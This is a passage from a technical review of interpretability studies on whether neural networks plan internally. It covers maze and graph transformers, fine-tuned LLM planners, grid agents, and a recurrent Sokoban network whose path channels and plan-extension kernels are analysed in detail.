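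The causal evidence is also incomplete, because the researchers blocked attention to tokens but did not change the marks to see whether the agent would follow a different path, which would be a stronger test. They analyzed in detail only the best of several training runs for each environment, although a six-layer network and one trained with different state vectors gave similar patterns of influence. The training examples were labeled with the optimal action, which favors a network that works out the route in a new maze. A return-conditioned network instead learns to match whatever the recorded agent did.

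## Transformers trained on mazes, plans and games written as text

A transformer can learn to solve mazes from text alone. Each training example describes a maze, names a start and a goal, and lists the squares on a path between them. The network learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so it imitates recorded solutions much as an offline-RL sequence model imitates recorded actions, except that it receives a goal instead of a target return.

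Some results from text-trained transformers are relevant to the Decision Transformer because the training methods are so similar. If a text-trained network computes routes internally, then a transformer can learn to do this by predicting recorded moves. If the network fails because of its training loss, a Decision Transformer may well fail in the same way.

The comparison is limited, however, because the training data differ. The written solutions are usually correct and often the shortest possible, so a network that imitates them perfectly will solve the problem. In many of these tasks every maze is also new, so the network can't rely on a stored route. Because a Decision Transformer usually learns from recordings of mixed quality in one unchanging environment, it has less need to plan. Some of the language models below did not learn their task from recorded solutions.

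### A map of the maze inside the network

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on small mazes without loops, so only one route led to each goal. The text for each maze lists every pair of connected squares in random order, with a semicolon after each pair, and then gives the start, the goal and the path. The researchers studied two six-layer networks, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of test mazes and differed mainly in how they encoded a token's position in the text.

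In both networks, first-layer attention heads gather the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows them. The activations at the semicolons therefore form a list of the maze's connections. Ivanitskiy and colleagues had earlier used linear probes to find such representations in maze-solving transformers, but Spies and colleagues report that the earlier team could not isolate any that affected the network's behavior.

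Spies and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. One of the maze networks had a single feature for each connection. The other combined a connection-specific feature with a general one that appeared at all semicolons. The researchers think interventions based on linear probes failed because changing the activations along a probe's direction would also disturb the general feature.

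They then switched on the feature for a connection that was not in the text. In one example, the network drew a path through the new opening, although the text described a wall there. Adding connections worked better than removing them. In the network with the two-part code, adding worked in 35% of cases and removing never did. The failed removals provide little evidence about its map, because this network couldn't solve mazes with that many connections even without an intervention.

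This is good evidence that the networks use an internal map to choose their path, but a map is different from a plan. For the delivery robot, a map would contain "the dock leads to the corridor" and "the corridor leads to the office", while a plan would be "drive in, then turn right". The text already contains the map, and the first layer only collects it. The experiments do not show how the later layers turn it into a route. In a maze without loops, a network could eliminate dead ends until only the correct path remained, without comparing routes. It could also work outward from the goal, as Fang and Rajan proposed for their tree maze. Changing the map would change the path in either case.

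### What recorded paths teach about a graph

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to the Decision Transformer's situation, because the environment stays the same. It is a graph with one-way connections, and the network never receives a description of it. Each training sequence gives a start, a goal and a path between them. At test time the network has to write a path for a new start and goal.

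To choose a correct next node, it needs to know which nodes are adjacent to the current one and which of those can reach the goal. The researchers prove that a one-layer transformer of sufficient width can store both facts for every node. To find out whether training would put them there, they analyzed a simplified network that scores each possible next node k by adding two learned numbers:

score(k | current node i, goal j) = M(i, k) + V(j, k)

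A softmax turns the scores into probabilities P. Let N(i, j, k) be the number of times that k followed i on a recorded path to j, and let N(i, j) be the total over all k. The loss then changes with V as follows:

∂loss/∂V(j, k) = Σᵢ [ N(i, j) · P(k | i, j) − N(i, j, k) ]

Suppose the data contain paths to j, but k is never the next node on any of them. The last term is then always zero and the gradient is positive, so training keeps lowering V(j, k). The same argument applies to M. So M learns which connections occurred in the data, and V learns which nodes occurred on recorded paths to each goal. A path's starting node does not count, because it is never the next step.

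For example, a graph might have four nodes, with connections from A to B, from A to C and from B to D, so that C is a dead end. The data contain one path along each connection. If a user asks for a path from A to D, no path in the data covers the whole route.

| Possible next node | Recorded connection from A (M) | Recorded as a step toward D (V) |
|---|---|---|
| B | yes | no |
| C | yes | no |
| D | no | yes |

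The correct next step is B, which requires joining "A to B" and "B to D". But B appears only as the starting node of the path to D, so V adds nothing to its score. If all weights start at zero, B and C remain exactly tied throughout training. The impossible jump straight to D also competes with them, because D is a recorded step toward D.

The simplified network can join paths at a node if a recording passed through that node on its way to the goal. For example, if another recording had gone from a fifth node through B to D, B would count as a step toward D, and the network could go from A to B to D although no recording took that route. The robot's corridor meets this condition because the lobby operators passed through it on their way to the office. The network can't infer that B leads to D when the data show this only through a path that starts at B, or only through a chain of separate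 paths.

The researchers also trained ordinary transformers with one to six layers on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. In the one-layer networks that performed well, almost all the attention went to the goal, as the simplified model assumes. The weights for nodes that could reach a goal but had not been recorded doing so were nearly as low as those for nodes that could not reach it. In most cases, accuracy was much lower on pairs like A and D, even for six-layer networks.

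Wang and colleagues argue that learning unrecorded reachability would increase the training loss. This is true of the simplified network, which uses the same number V(D, B) at every current node. When the current node is B and the goal is D, the next node in the training data is D rather than B, so training lowers V(D, B). But A and D never occur together as current node and goal, so the loss does not directly penalize any answer for that pair. A more flexible network could answer correctly without increasing its loss. In the experiments, the trained transformers usually did not answer correctly, which is stronger evidence than the argument about the loss.

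Other training objectives might help. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a similar path-finding task in models trained to predict several tokens at once.

### Later steps and unused routes

Networks that get a new graph in every input may work differently. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT models to find paths in such graphs. They looked for information about later steps in the activations computed before the answer begins. To measure this information, they compressed the activations into a limited set of codes and estimated mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another.

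In an artificial grammar, where the next word depends mostly on the words just before it, this information dropped to about a fifth within ten tokens. In path-finding, by contrast, when a path had two nodes between start and goal, the early activations contained more information about the second node than about the first. The researchers suggest that the network may work backward from the goal.

Each problem had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the network wrote one correct route, its earlier activations also contained information about the other. On short paths, they contained 7.6 times as much information about that other route as about the decoy. On longer paths, where the network solved only 60% of problems compared with 92% on short ones, they contained 1.45 times as much.

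A network that represents both correct routes resembles a planner that keeps an alternative available, but it might only be marking every node on a route to the goal, without comparing the routes. The study did not alter the activations, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

### Valid actions in fine-tuned planners

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned a much larger network, a language model with 9 billion parameters. They trained it on plans for two classic puzzles: Blocksworld, in which an arm stacks blocks, and a simplified version of Logistics, in which airplanes deliver packages. The fine-tuned models reached the goal in about 99% of new problems of the sizes seen in training.

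The researchers also tested whether the models represented the rules of the puzzles. They stopped each plan at a random step, added every possible next action, and trained linear probes to tell valid actions from invalid ones. An action is valid if the rules allow it at that point. For example, the arm cannot pick up a block that has another on top. From the middle layers on, the probes were almost perfect, whichever kind of plan the model had been trained on.

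Linear probes could not recover the puzzle's full state. They could detect whether the arm was empty, but were poor at identifying which block was on which or where a package was. Emami and colleagues note that this may be partly because some of these statements were rarely true, which makes them harder for a probe to learn.

The models' output probabilities depended heavily on the training data. The table shows how often a model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one, and how often it reached the goal in Blocksworld problems with more blocks than the three to five it was trained on.

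| Training plans | Valid actions ranked first, Blocksworld | Valid actions ranked first, Logistics | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36% | 33% | 53% | 0% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% | 59% | 6% |

Training on optimal plans gives a model little basis for ranking a useless but valid action above an impossible one, since neither appears in the data. Random walks contain many useless actions, so a model trained on them learns to give such actions some probability. Emami and colleagues conclude that models generally recover the rules better when the training data cover more of the possible states. The table only partly supports this. When the researchers removed repeated states to widen the coverage, the model ranked actions less accurately but solved larger problems. The model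 that ranked actions most accurately solved none of the larger problems.

The probes' near-perfect accuracy shows that the activations contain information about what the rules allow. It doesn't show that the model considers several actions before choosing one, because the researchers put each action into the input themselves. A valid action can also lead away from the goal. The researchers did not test whether changing the representations would change the plan, and they say it is unclear whether the model uses these representations.

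### Decoding a plan before and after written reasoning

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a plan in an agent's activations. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, without further training. The agent was given a grid with walls as text, wrote out its reasoning and moved one square at a time toward a goal. The researchers tried to predict its next ten moves from the activations just before the reasoning, and separately from those just after it.

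A powerful decoder could work out the route itself from the agent's position and the goal. To reduce this risk, the researchers used a small transformer that predicted all ten moves at once. Predicting them one by one would have let it extend a plausible route from its earlier guesses, such as by adding a third rightward step after two. They also compared decoders of different sizes. If the decoder computed the route, a larger one should do better, but the two-layer decoder generally beat the four-layer one.

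The two-layer decoder predicted the first move correctly in 41.5% of episodes from activations before reasoning, and in 66.5% from activations after reasoning. The later activations also gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, but the earlier ones were better for sequences of five or more. From the earlier activations, the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of episodes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations encode from the longer route toward the next move.

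Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction. Separate probes could locate the agent and the goal to within about two squares on average, which is enough to guess much of a route through an open grid. The one-layer decoder also lost accuracy quickly on longer sequences, so it may still be inferring some of the moves itself. The result is consistent with either a rough internal plan or a rough map from which the decoder infers likely moves.

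Interventions were inconclusive. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid with the agent or goal in a different place. This changed the agent's choice only when they replaced them in all layers at once, at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the action. Replacing activations in a single layer at the tokens they had used for decoding had no effect.

The written reasoning may also contain a plan, but that plan would not be internal, because the model writes it out token by token, as the Trajectory Transformer does with its forecasts.

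### Values that do not determine the action

Planning also requires evaluating actions by their consequences. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for such evaluations in GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models, again without training them on the task. In a five-by-five grid, the agent could see only the four adjacent squares at each step but kept a record of what it had already seen. The researchers defined the value of a move as

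V(s, a) = −(shortest distance to the goal after the move, on the map known so far)

Squares not yet seen count as free. A linear probe trained to predict the four values ranked the best move first in nearly every situation, including many where the agent chose a worse one. In less than 2% of situations, the agent chose a good move but the probe ranked the moves wrongly. The agents often went back and forth between the same squares even though their activations contained enough information to choose better moves.

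| Model | Wrong move, correct ranking by the probe | Goals reached, normally | Goals reached, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 58.3% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 34.2% | 59% | 68% |

Pushing the activations along the probe's own direction had little effect on the agents' choices. Another method worked more consistently. The researchers compared activations for inputs that differed in whether a square was blocked, and learned a matrix B that predicts the change in activations, Δh, from the change in values, Δv:

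B minimizes Σ ‖Δh − B Δv‖² + λ‖B‖²

The last term keeps the entries of B small. A program favors a move by adding the corresponding change to the activations in a late layer. For the results in the last column of the table, the probe selected the move to favor at each step.

The improvement for the smallest model is substantial. The improvements for the other two are less certain because each model was tested on only 100 grids. The program also replaced moves into known obstacles with the highest-scoring valid move, which may account for some of the gain. On a simulated shopping website, the same approach raised the average reward of all three models, for example from 0.358 to 0.452 for the larger Qwen model.

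Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent values without reliably using them. Under Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, this would be evaluation that fails to influence action. But the probe may have computed part of the evaluation itself. The activations also contain a very accurate map of the squares seen so far, and a probe trained on 1,200 grids could learn to estimate distances from that map. Luo and colleagues showed that the probe beat a rule that ignores obstacles, but training the same probe on the raw map, as Bush and colleagues do, would have been a stronger check.

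### Written look-ahead in tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied small language models that learned tic-tac-toe by trial and error instead of from recorded games. A model earned a reward for writing in the required format, for making a legal move and, in the harder version of the task, for choosing a best move. A program that searches the game to the end identified the best moves. Training raised the share of positions in which the strongest model chose a best move from 8% to about 76%.

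The researchers applied linear probes to the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes its reasoning. The probes scored 1.00 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at identifying whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, both before and after training. For the strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a need to block, they scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after, even though the model became much better at the game.

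The model might still work out the strategy while writing its reasoning, which the probes would miss. To test the point where the model chooses its move, Nagar and Tan copied activations between boards that differed in the position of one piece. Copying activations near the end of the network made the model play the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the intervention. Copying them in earlier layers had no effect. So the late activations determine the move, but the experiment does not show whether a search produced them.

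The model does sometimes write out something like a search. In one example, it played O and only two squares were empty. It wrote that taking one would make X block in the center, so O could "force a win". But X already occupied the center and was threatening to win on both empty squares, so O would lose either way. The paper counts the chosen move as optimal, which is true only because both moves lost. In a second example, the model chose an optimal move after writing that one square was empty, when six were.

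Nagar and Tan conclude that the model tries to look ahead in words without basing this on an accurate picture of the board. Two examples are too few to tell how often this happens, but they show that neither a written plan nor an optimal move is enough to establish that a model has searched ahead.

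## The recurrent network that plans in Sokoban

The best evidence that a neural network can learn to plan internally comes from a recurrent network that learned to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It is not a transformer or return-conditioned, and it learned by trial and error instead of from recordings. Two teams with one researcher in common have studied the internals of networks with this design. One team found readable plans and used them to steer the agent, and the other traced much of the computation that builds such plans to individual weights.

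### A puzzle that punishes hasty moves

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It sees the whole grid, and its moves have no random effects. It pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. In the version Bush and colleagues used, the agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.01 points per step.

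The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory has the shape of a grid. Each of the DRC's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from the numbers for that square and its eight neighbors. The network also pools information from the whole board, so distant squares can influence each other quickly.

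All three layers run three times before every move, and each round is called a "tick". The observation therefore passes through nine layers of computation before the agent acts, and the memory carries over to the next move. One output of the network scores the possible moves, and another estimates future reward, which helps in training. Bush and colleagues gave their DRC no model of the game and no search procedure. They trained it for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels of the same kind.

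### More levels solved with time to think

DRC networks behave as if they planned. They do better at Sokoban than MuZero, which has a handwritten search, and they can solve levels with more boxes than the training levels had. They also solve more levels when researchers give them extra computation by making the agent stand still for the first few steps of a level while the network keeps running. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate of their DRC by 4.7%. The success rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

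Extra time would help a planner, but it might also help a network that applies rules of thumb without planning. The DRC's memory is blank at the start of a level, and most information about the board spreads only one square at a time, so rules of thumb would also work better once that information had spread.

Bush and colleagues designed a more specific test. In their levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a point but seals the corridor. The agent needed more thinking steps when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed none when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. This fits either a search that moves along the corridor or a simple warning signal that spreads from the far end, so the researchers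 had to look at the activations to tell which it was.

### Two forecasts for every square

A plan in Sokoban could take the form of a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Bush and colleagues thought it more likely that a network with a grid-shaped memory would write its plan on the grid. They defined two quantities for every square:

- The agent's approach direction is the side from which the agent will next enter the square.
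- The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode ended.

They then trained linear probes to predict these labels. A probe receives the 32 numbers g that one layer stores for a square, calculates a score for each of the five values k, and chooses the highest:

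score(k) = w_k · g

The probe has only 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to work out a route on its own. For comparison, the team trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. They also tried probes that take a block of nine squares as input.

Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a value and is usually right when it predicts that value. The table shows the average F1 score across the five values for probes on the network's last layer.

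| Probe input | Agent's approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Network's memory, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network's memory, nine squares | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Raw board, nine squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The single-square probe on the raw board is a weak baseline, since it receives only whether that square contains a wall, a box, a target or the agent. But comparing it with the probe on the network's memory still shows that the network, not the probe, computes the forecast from the layout. Adding more squares to the input improves the raw-board probe much more than the memory probe, so the network seems to store each forecast at the square it concerns.

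Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of moves. They trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes on the raw board, despite having 64 times as many parameters. The network apparently represents where things will move but does not directly represent when.

### Plans that grow from both ends

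When the decoded forecasts are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. They often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but most of these mistakes disappear within a few moves.

To watch the plans develop, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 ticks. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans matched the agent's later behavior increasingly well over those ticks. This measure compares the plan with what the agent does, not with the best solution, so it would also rise if the network were settling on a bad plan. But together with the additional levels solved, the rise suggests that the network uses the time to improve its plans.

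The paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, and several can grow in the same tick. This is bidirectional search, which can be much faster than searching from one end. It suits Sokoban unusually well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. In the corridor levels, the agent's path grows backward from the far box during the thinking steps. When the path reaches the mouth of the corridor, the agent changes its first push and moves the near box out of the way.

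Several tests used situations that never occurred in training. When the researchers removed the agent from the board, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels it later lost them. When they added a wall across a planned route partway through an episode, the network formed a new route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched to the shorter route in three of five examples. The researchers suspect that it treats some routes as complete and stops looking for improvements. A stored table of good moves could not produce these results, since every board was new.

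### Steering the agent onto a longer route

If these forecasts are plans, changing them should change what the agent does. Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, each made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In one set, the agent can take a short or a long path to the boxes. In the other, it can push a box along a short or a long path to a target. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter path.

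To change the plan at a square, the researchers added the probe's own vector for the value they wanted:

g′ = g + w_k

They added the vector for "never" along the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had passed that point. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. As a control, they repeated everything with random vectors of similar size. The success rates in percent were:

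| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The box results in the last layer are the clearest, because random vectors almost never worked there. But random vectors changed the agent's own path surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points in the last layer. Evidently, some disturbances of the short path are enough to send the agent the other way.

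Another possibility is that "never" acts like an imaginary wall, so that the researchers changed the network's map instead of its plan. When they added only the directions, without the "never" vectors, success fell sharply for the agent's path but much less for the box's route. The box result is therefore better evidence that the network follows its plan. Even if "never" did act like a wall, the network would still have to find the other route on its own.

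Steering can also help the agent. Without thinking steps, it solved none of a further 200 levels in which pushing a box too early would seal a corridor. Adding the right direction vectors let it solve many of them, still without thinking steps. In the second layer, vectors marking that the agent would walk into the corridor helped, but vectors marking a different push for the box did no better than random ones. In the third layer, marking the push was much more effective. This suggests that the network detects a conflict between its plans in or just after the second layer and chooses the box's route later.

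Bush and colleagues also followed the network through the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately their probes decoded the two forecasts, the more additional levels the network solved when given five thinking steps. The correlation is strong, but many abilities improve together early in training, so it is weaker evidence of planning than the steering results.

Most of this evidence comes from one trained network. The paper also reports evidence of planning in DRC networks with more and with fewer ticks, in a DRC that plays a different grid game, Mini PacMan, and in a ResNet that plays Sokoban. The ResNet has no recurrent memory, so planning in Sokoban doesn't seem to require the DRC's repeated computation. The Mini PacMan probing results are preliminary.

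### Detours that buy computing time

Taufeeque's team trained its own DRC, with the same three layers and three ticks, for 2 billion steps. They tested it on a standard set of hard levels instead of specially designed ones. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

Simply adding a probe's vector did not work well enough on these levels, so Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise change. For an activation h and a probe vector p, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

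h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) · p / ‖p‖²

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. This intervention moved the box in the requested direction in 49.3% of cases, and it often failed when the push would have left a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Interventions on the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7.1% and 20.7% of cases, respectively.

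When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan. They had changed only one square, and the rest of the memory still contained the original plan. That could explain the return without assuming that the network judges its plans.

They also found an odd habit. The agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step costs it reward. On medium-difficulty levels they counted 13,702 loops, most of which started within the first five moves. They suspected that training had favored these detours because they give the network more ticks before a move it can't undo. Several results support this:

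- Plans were worse at the start of a loop than at comparable moments elsewhere, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%.
- During loops, the decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 otherwise.
- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same course for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

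New networks were trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agents stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. This is stronger evidence for planning than the benefit of forced thinking steps, because the agents learned to delay without being forced to.

The extra time mainly prevents early mistakes. In levels that the agent can solve only with six thinking steps, going without those steps makes it push the first box onto a target about four steps too soon.

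However, the team didn't find the signs of search that Bush and colleagues had described. Search here meant generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and the team saw no evidence that the network held competing plans at the same time. The thinking time a level required also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The team concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a single plan without explicitly comparing it with others.

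### Channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later analyzed the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) and read its plans without probes. In each of the three layers, the 32 numbers for each square belong to 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the whole board. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many directly represent future movement in one direction. For example, a channel for "box down" is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box down.

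They call these path channels and count 59 of them. Twenty concern boxes, ten concern the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark the next action, eight mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions, which a map with one arrow per square couldn't represent. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel and copies it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

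To test whether these channels store the plan, the team erased the information they carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute it from the current board. The success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

Changing the channels also controlled the agent's next move better than changing activations along a probe's direction:

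| Target of the intervention | Agent took the requested move |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |
| Channels for the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |

The agent channels score lower because they influence the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that merely correlate with future moves. This explanation fits the general weakness of probes, though for boxes the probes did only slightly worse.

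The network turns its plan into an action in a fairly simple way. The agent channels copy the planned box pushes, shift them one square to where the agent has to stand, and add a path from the agent to the box. Another set of channels picks out the planned move at the agent's current square. A final set spreads that move across the board, where the output layer reads it.

### How a path grows and how a dead end disappears

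Since each channel has a meaning, the weights between channels have one too. A kernel is the small block of weights with which a layer updates each square from its neighbors. The researchers found kernels that copy a planned move to the next square along, which they call plan-extension kernels. Leaving out the LSTM's gates, the update for a channel that represents pushing a box to the right looks roughly like this:

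right(x, y) ← f[ a · right(x−1, y) + b · right(x+1, y) + c · down(x, y−1) + start(x, y) − obstacle(x, y) − d · rivals(x, y) ]

Here x counts squares from the left, y counts them from the top, and f keeps the result within limits. The terms do the following:

1. The "start" term places the first arrows beside boxes and targets.
2. The term with a extends a path forward. If the agent pushes a box right from the previous square, the box arrives here and can continue.
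3. The term with b extends a path backward. If a box has to leave the next square toward the right, it could have come from here.
4. The term with c lets a path turn, in this case from down to right. It has smaller weights, so paths go straight until something stops them.
5. The "obstacle" term makes the channel negative at walls.
6. The "rivals" term subtracts the activity of other directions at the same square.

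The kernels therefore contain part of a model of the game, the part that predicts where a box ends up after each push, although nobody trained the network to predict this. Extending a path backward from a target resembles how dynamic programming passes values backward. But Q-learning passes values backward during training, while the DRC extends paths in its activations before it moves, on a board it has never seen.

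The same mechanism removes dead ends. In one large level, a path growing backward from a target reached a fork, went straight on, turned, and ran into a wall, where the channel became strongly negative. The extension kernels then carried the negative value back along the path, weakening that branch until the other branch at the fork could replace it and connect to the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network's path went straight through the wall.

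They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when a planned move was fading next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the planned move in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure is probably lower because negative values have other uses there, such as suppressing a competing route.

The "rivals" term settles such competition. In a level with two equally good routes around a corner, both were visible at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the team set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. So the network can hold two candidate plans at once, which the 2024 study had not found.

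### A weight change that lets plans travel farther

With a small replacement for its output layer, the DRC can play on boards larger than the 10 × 10 grids (outer walls included) it trained on. It solved zig-zag mazes of up to 15 × 15 squares but failed at 16 × 16, no matter how much thinking time it had. It failed because the channel activity that represents a path faded as the path grew longer and didn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

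The team therefore multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2. The paths then stayed strong for longer, and the network solved zig-zag mazes up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of the level with the fork, which it had previously failed at 30 × 30. (The main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the largest level, but the appendix shows the network stuck in a loop at that setting.) The researchers also tried scaling other groups of weights, with less success, so although their account of the failure was correct, it did not specify exactly which weights to change.

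The same kinds of channels and extension kernels appeared in four more networks trained from different starting weights. Most of them also had the pattern in which directions suppress one another. In the main network, this pattern emerged after only 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

### Whether the network evaluates its plans

Bush and colleagues relied on selected examples as evidence of evaluation, one of their three conditions for planning. In one, the network first planned a short route for a box through a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, it replaced that route with a longer one. In others, it routed two boxes to the same target and then rerouted one of them. These examples come from specially built levels, and the researchers do not report how often the network corrects a bad plan.

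The 2025 analysis identifies a mechanism for rejecting bad routes and includes an experiment that disables it, both of which were missing before. A predicted collision with a wall weakens the plan that leads to it, and the agent acts on what remains, so the network evaluates plans in the sense of checking whether a route works.

It is less clear that the network compares the quality of two workable routes. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partial paths to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network took the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it took the shorter. It seems to take whichever path connects first with the stronger signal. Short paths usually win because they take fewer ticks to complete, so the network rarely needs to calculate that a long path takes more moves.

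The researchers nevertheless compare the activity in the path channels to a value function, since it rises along promising routes, falls along blocked ones and determines which competing route the network chooses. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal optimization. Whether the label fits depends on how much evaluation a mesa-optimizer must perform. The network searches for a route that works, and its preference for short routes is largely a by-product of how the search runs. This still counts as planning by Bush and colleagues' definition, and it goes well beyond look-ahead, because the network forms alternatives and discards some based on what they would lead to.

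Parts of its behavior remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, turns to another, and comes back, and the analysis does not explain when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can also change which route it chooses, with no apparent benefit.

### Chosen concepts and a grid-shaped network

Bush and colleagues chose in advance which two quantities to probe for, and a probe can detect only what it is trained to detect. They also searched for a list of moves and found none, which shows that the procedure can produce a negative result. Later analysis of the path channels confirmed the two quantities without probes. However, people labeled those channels by hand, and an automatic method only partly reproduced the labels for box and agent channels, with an F1 score of 73.7%.

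Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI agents would arrive at the same findings. In their simulated research community, Station, six language-model agents were given a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans. They had no access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' results. Du and Chung divided those results into 11 findings, of which the language-model agents recovered an average of 8.33 over three runs. They were better at finding readable forecasts than at using them to steer the Sokoban agent, and they did not discover that it searches from both ends.

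Chung also co-wrote the original study, so this is not an independent replication. The language models came out in 2026, after the original paper, so their training data may have included it. The failures of two other AI research systems may be more informative. These systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings, and Du and Chung suggest that they did badly partly because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on. Researchers can miss a plan if they look for it in the wrong form. This could also happen with a Decision Transformer, so a few failed probes would not rule out planning.

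The network's architecture is a more serious reason to doubt that the results extend to other models. The DRC has one memory cell for each square of the board, and its kernels connect neighboring squares, just as a push moves a box to a neighboring square. It can therefore extend a path with a few repeated weights. The ResNet and Mini PacMan results do not remove the concern, since a ResNet also processes its input as a grid and Mini PacMan is another grid game. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, and Taufeeque and colleagues note that a transformer might learn a different algorithm.

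A standard Decision Transformer has no such grid to write on, and it computes each action in a single pass. In its usual tasks, such as making a simulated robot run, a hasty move also rarely causes permanent failure. In Sokoban, the risk of such failure creates a strong incentive to learn planning during training.

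## Look-ahead in chess networks that play without search

The network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero is an intermediate case between the Sokoban network and the Decision Transformer. Like a Decision Transformer, it is a transformer trained by supervised prediction on recorded games, but the games came from a program that searches, and the network receives no target return. In difficult positions, it represents some of its own later moves and uses them to choose its current move. In some positions, it computes the right move this way but plays a different one.

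### A network trained to predict the results of search

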